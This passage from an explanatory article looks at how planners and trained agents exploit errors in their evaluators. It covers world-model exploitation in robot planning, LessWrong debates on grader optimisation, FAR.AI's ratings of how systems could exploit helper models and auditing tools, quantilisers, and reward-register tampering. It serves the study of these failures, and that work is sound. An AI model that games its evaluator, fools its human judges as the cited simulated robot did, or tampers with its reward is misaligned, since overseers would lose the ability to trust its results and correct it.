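| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the data | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty when five world models disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| World model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

The five models had learned from the same faulty records, which may explain why measuring their disagreement failed to catch many bad plans. The round-trip check uses a small separate network to estimate the total action needed to get from each predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises the plan if its actions differ from this total. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It gave no significant benefit where the standard search already worked well, and in one maze test the success rate fell from 100% to 92%.

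Replanning can also limit the damage, because the robot observes where its first actions have taken it. On the wall task, the standard search solved 88% of problems when it could make a second plan, and the check raised this only to 89%. That search stopped after ten rounds, before its plans started getting worse. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

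## Must a planning AI's evaluator be robust to its own search?

The robot planners exploited errors in world models that had looked normal in ordinary tests. Some AI-safety researchers expect future AI systems to exploit errors in learned goals in the same way. If a system searches for the plan that its evaluator scores highest, it could find one that the evaluator greatly overrates, which could be dangerous even if nobody attacks the system. Others reply that a capable agent would not choose plans that way. Much of this debate took place on the forum LessWrong, and it relies more on thought experiments than on measurements.

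### The planner as the adversary

A public chatbot has to withstand users who try to break it. *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a question posted in 2023, asks why a system without attackers would need the same protection. If the system itself is trying to break its safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake.

A user called DaemonicSigil answered that the agent's own planner is the attacker. In DaemonicSigil's example, an agent has a world model, an action network that suggests promising actions, and a value network that scores the outcomes. The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible futures and takes the action with the best expected score. If the value network greatly overrates some bad outcome, the search will tend to find that outcome because of its high score, even if no part of the agent is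 hostile.

DaemonicSigil gives the example of designers who want diamonds, but whose value network gives the same score to "Liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make. An agent that maximises the score will make Liemonds. The designers will be unhappy, even though the plan is excellent by the agent's own values.

However, the argument doesn't require a perfect evaluator. A flawed plan wins only if the search can reach it and its error is larger than the real advantage of the best sound plan. If an agent can make 100 Liemonds with the resources needed for one diamond, it will still prefer diamonds as long as the value network scores each Liemond at less than a hundredth of a diamond. AlphaZero and Stockfish choose moves with imperfect evaluators and play extremely well, partly because finished games and deeper searches expose many of the errors. DaemonicSigil's conclusion is therefore most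 convincing for agents that have many possible actions and little reliable feedback about the results.

### Helpers that a stronger system could exploit

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose researchers worked on the Go attacks, applied similar reasoning to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it points out that most alignment methods use "helper" models to train or check a main system. If the main system can exploit a helper's errors, the method may fail. FAR.AI gave its own subjective ratings of five approaches:

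| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the first approach, training rewards the main system for high scores from the helper, so it also encourages the system to exploit the helper's errors. This happened in the reward-model experiments described earlier. Scalable oversight uses AI helpers to judge work that people can't easily check, for example by having two models debate, but it still trains the main system on the resulting judgement.

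Imitation learning only trains a system to match human examples, so the system has little incentive to exploit anything, but its performance is limited to roughly human level. Imitative amplification aims to exceed that level by letting a model trained by imitation put smaller questions to copies of itself. The model's ability is rated high because it has a lot of information about its own weaknesses, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail.

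Developers who adjust the main system's training and try again after each failed audit are selecting for systems that pass, including any that pass because the auditing tool is wrong. This is true even though the tool only inspects the system and doesn't train it.

The ratings assume that the helpers stay vulnerable. Developers can retrain a reward model when the main system starts to exploit it, but FAR.AI warns that this works only if people recognise the problem in time. In one case, a simulated robot learned to appear to grasp an object, which fooled the people judging it.

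FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before "transformative" AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so a system would still qualify if an attacker could always trick it into giving up 10% more resources in a trade. FAR.AI therefore favoured work on alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers, which it considered more neglected than work on robustness itself.

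### Agents that do not maximise a grade

In the LessWrong thread, a user called cfoster0 disagreed with DaemonicSigil, arguing that people plan with methods that have worked before, rather than running every possible plan through an evaluation function and accepting the one with the highest score. People also avoid methods likely to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing plan possible. On this view, an agent that can decide how to plan could do the same. If it wants diamonds, it has reason to study geology, but no reason to search for strange inputs that would fool its own evaluator.

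Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, developed this position in a series of essays in 2022. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Turner criticises a design in which an actor proposes plans and aims only for a high score from a grader. Such an actor has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. The grader can be a mathematical function inside the agent, and the problem arises even if the agent never tampers with it.

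Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One cares about doing those things, while the other cares about getting a high rating from her. They act alike at first, but then the second child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. As this child gets smarter, it finds and exploits more of these errors, whereas the first child has no use for them. Turner adds that the problem would arise even for a grader of simple tasks, such as moving a strawberry, if a superintelligent actor could choose any plan in the real world. This suggests to Turner that the design is at fault and that the complexity of human values is not the main difficulty.

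Turner and DaemonicSigil both expect an agent that maximises a flawed score over a huge set of plans to find the flaws, and cfoster0 also accepted that such an agent would need a robust evaluator. They disagree about whether capable agents will work that way. Critics asked Turner whether avoiding the problem meant giving up planning, which is too useful to abandon. Turner replied that planning is fine, as long as the agent doesn't treat a grader's output as its goal.

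That line is hard to draw in an actual program. Turner sketched an agent that values diamonds, with one routine that predicts a plan's consequences, another that scores them for diamonds, and a third that suggests changes to the plan. A critic asked why this was not also optimising a grader's output, since the changes seemed to be made only to raise the score. Turner maintained that it was different. But whatever the agent's motive, if it compares many modified plans and keeps the highest-scoring one, the optimiser's curse applies. The robot planners that Tian and colleagues tested in 2026 had no awareness that they were exploiting a world model's errors, yet longer searches still led them to false predictions. Turner's distinction may explain why an agent would not deliberately look for errors, but the agent can still find them by accident.

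Another answer in the thread uses people as evidence that values need not be robust to every input, since we manage by not seeking out extreme errors in our own judgement. In its example, a genie writes a 30,000-word book to be as convincing as possible about how to solve alignment, and we should probably not believe it. People are good evidence that a limited planner can act sensibly with imperfect values, but weaker evidence about an AI system that compares millions of plans. FAR.AI also notes that some people have lost their possessions or their lives through manipulation by cults.

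### Errors that appear after deployment

Training can correct the errors an agent finds during training, so the discussion turned to situations the agent meets only later. DaemonicSigil supposed that only one type of Liemond was possible during training, and that the designers had taught the value network to reject it. A second type becomes possible after deployment. An intelligent agent is likely to think of making it, and the value network may give it a very high score.

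cfoster0 did not claim that the agent would recognise the new fakes. If someone offered it a Liemond, it might happily accept. But producing Liemonds takes different steps from producing diamonds, and the agent has learned only to pursue the steps that lead to diamonds. It might look up how diamonds form or visit a jeweller, and these activities would teach it more about real diamonds. The unfamiliar input might get an enormous score, but the agent has never received that score and has no habit of seeking it.

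DaemonicSigil replied that a good optimiser can find new routes to a high score without having practised them. For example, a person who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer could later simulate them, although that person was never rewarded for this plan. Limits on what the agent considers might remove 995 of 1,000 bad plans, but the optimiser would still search for the other five. DaemonicSigil doubted that these limits would generalise to new situations any better than the value network itself.

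They also disagreed about how training would affect the habit of trying strange plans. In DaemonicSigil's example, the agent finds a new error in the value network every 100 training steps, and people take about 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, the false score rewards the part of the agent that suggested the plan. After the correction, the reward stops, but nothing penalises the suggestion. cfoster0 thought the habit would still weaken, because training would keep strengthening the parts of the agent that make real diamonds.

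They eventually agreed that the crux was whether the agent optimises its value function's output. cfoster0 saw the value function as a forecast that helps train the agent, which may use its planner to pursue a goal such as "get diamonds" without ever trying to maximise that output. DaemonicSigil had in mind a search that uses the value function to choose actions directly. Each is probably right about a different kind of agent.

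Without a search, the Atari agents of Hallak and colleagues behaved much as cfoster0 expected. When the researchers added a search for the highest predicted value to trained agents, many behaved as DaemonicSigil feared. Agents that trained with the search generally did better, so the result doesn't mean that every planner will fail.

Another comment challenged the idea that an agent can safely rely on what has worked before. To learn from experience, the agent needs a reliable way to tell afterwards what worked. If it also mistakes Liemonds for diamonds in hindsight, further learning will strengthen the error. cfoster0's agent might avoid this by learning more about diamonds before it makes any Liemonds, but nothing guarantees that it will learn in that order.

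DaemonicSigil did not expect an agent to fool itself in every possible way. An agent that wants a million dollars could alter its own mind to believe it had the money, but its present value function would correctly score that future as one without the money. If the same function counts counterfeit notes as real, though, it will give a high score to a plan to print them, and the agent may act on that mistaken value without any wish to deceive itself.

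### Choosing among natural samples

cfoster0 also described a compromise between free optimisation and no search at all. Suppose a face classifier gives absurdly high scores to some images that contain no face. A search over all possible images would find them. If an image generator trained on real faces instead produces 10,000 pictures, the five with the highest scores will probably still show faces. DaemonicSigil agreed with this prediction. Picking the best of 10,000 is only about 13 bits of selection (because $2^{13}$ is roughly 8,000), and the method is safe as long as it would take more bits than that to make the generator produce an adversarial image.

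Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantiliser" makes this idea exact. It chooses a plan as follows:

1. The designers choose a base distribution $\gamma$, such as the plans that a competent person might propose.
2. The evaluator ranks the plans by score.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring plans that together have a probability of $q$ under $\gamma$.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

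The last step divides the probability of every remaining plan by $q$, and the other plans now have a probability of zero. If $Q$ is the new distribution, then $Q(p)\le\gamma(p)/q$ for every plan $p$. For any measure of harm $c(p)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

With $q=1\%$, expected harm can rise at most 100-fold. A flaw found in one base plan in a million will therefore affect at most one choice in 10,000, even if every flawed plan gets a perfect score and the designers don't know what the flaw is.

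The earlier example of an evaluator that overrates one candidate in 10,000 by 10 points shows how the choice of $q$ matters. True values again follow a standard normal distribution:

| Fraction kept, *q* | Chance of choosing an overrated plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | almost 100% | about 0 |

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any output more than $N$ times as likely. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often use when they train a language model on a reward model, is weaker because it limits only an average. Suppose the trained model behaves like the original 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time produces one output that originally had a probability of $e^{-100}$. The KL divergence is only about 0.94. A 1% quantiliser has a larger divergence, 4.6, but it would practically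 never produce that output.

A quantiliser limits benefits in the same way as harm. If one base plan in a billion would solve a problem, a 1% quantiliser will choose such a plan at most once in ten million attempts on average. It can improve on ordinary plans but can't reliably find the rare, brilliant plans that might be the reason for building a powerful planner.

The guarantee also covers only a single choice. Over 1,000 separate decisions, a risk of one in 10,000 each time adds up to nearly 10%. If the program instead builds a plan in 20 steps and keeps the top 1% at every step, the guarantee limits the increase in harm only to a factor of $100^{20}$, which is no protection.

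The most important assumption is that the base distribution is rarely harmful. Turner asks whether any suitable cutoff exists if the base distribution treats all possible plans as equally likely. A distribution of plans that people might propose seems much safer, but designers would have only a learned imitation of it, and they would need to know how often that imitation produces harmful plans. A million harmless samples would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a million. A 1% quantiliser could produce harmful plans up to 100 times as often, or about three times in 10,000, which may still be too high if the harm is a catastrophe.

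### Could adversarial training remove the errors?

How an agent searches would matter much less if designers could remove the evaluator's large errors. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI-safety researchers, disagreed about whether this was possible. Yudkowsky expected that, even with more computing power, networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary by the standards of the training data but make the network fail. Christiano guessed that getting every small variation of an image right takes a larger network and more data, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

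Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, revisited their disagreement and found some support for Christiano, mainly in an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael J. Lee and James J. DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers against changes with a total length of up to 10, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. For comparison, two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. The attacks also changed what people saw when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same length had no effect. The networks' remaining errors therefore resembled human ones, which Davis took as a clue that better methods might eventually remove the squiggles.

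Later results are less encouraging. Progress on RobustBench has slowed, and even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested still accept far too wide a range of images. These results don't refute Christiano's prediction, which was about networks with enough capacity and data, but they suggest that the amounts needed may be very large.

A comment on Davis's essay raises a different objection. Adversarial training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and the correct label for each changed input. For photographs, researchers allow small changes and assume the label stays the same. A powerful planner might consider almost anything it could bring about, and nobody knows the right score for most of those outcomes. Asking people would be slow, and the experiment with altered images shows people can be fooled too.

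The objection is strong for agents with very broad powers but weaker for narrower ones. Adversarial training helped the robot planners of Agrawal and colleagues, and the conservative design models needed no true values for the new designs that their optimiser found. But knowing the allowed moves and the correct results is not enough for robustness. Both are known in Go, yet new adversaries still beat the programs after nine rounds of adversarial training.

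*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on a personal website, argues that adversarial training can also prepare an agent for the wrong kind of error. Let $R_t$ be the intended reward at time $t$, $\nu_t$ the error in the reward that the agent receives, and $\gamma$ now the discount on future rewards. Standard robust training chooses a policy $\pi$ for the worst errors, while an agent that can tamper with its own reward looks for the most favourable ones:

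$$\max_\pi\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big].$$

An agent that copes well when someone lowers its reward may still raise its own reward if it gets the chance.

As a remedy, the essay recommends policies that provably choose the same actions whatever the state of the reward channel, such as the memory register that stores the reward. It argues that an agent with such a policy would have no incentive to tamper, because tampering would not change its behaviour. But an agent could meet this condition and still tamper constantly, by setting the register to its maximum at every step regardless of the number already there.
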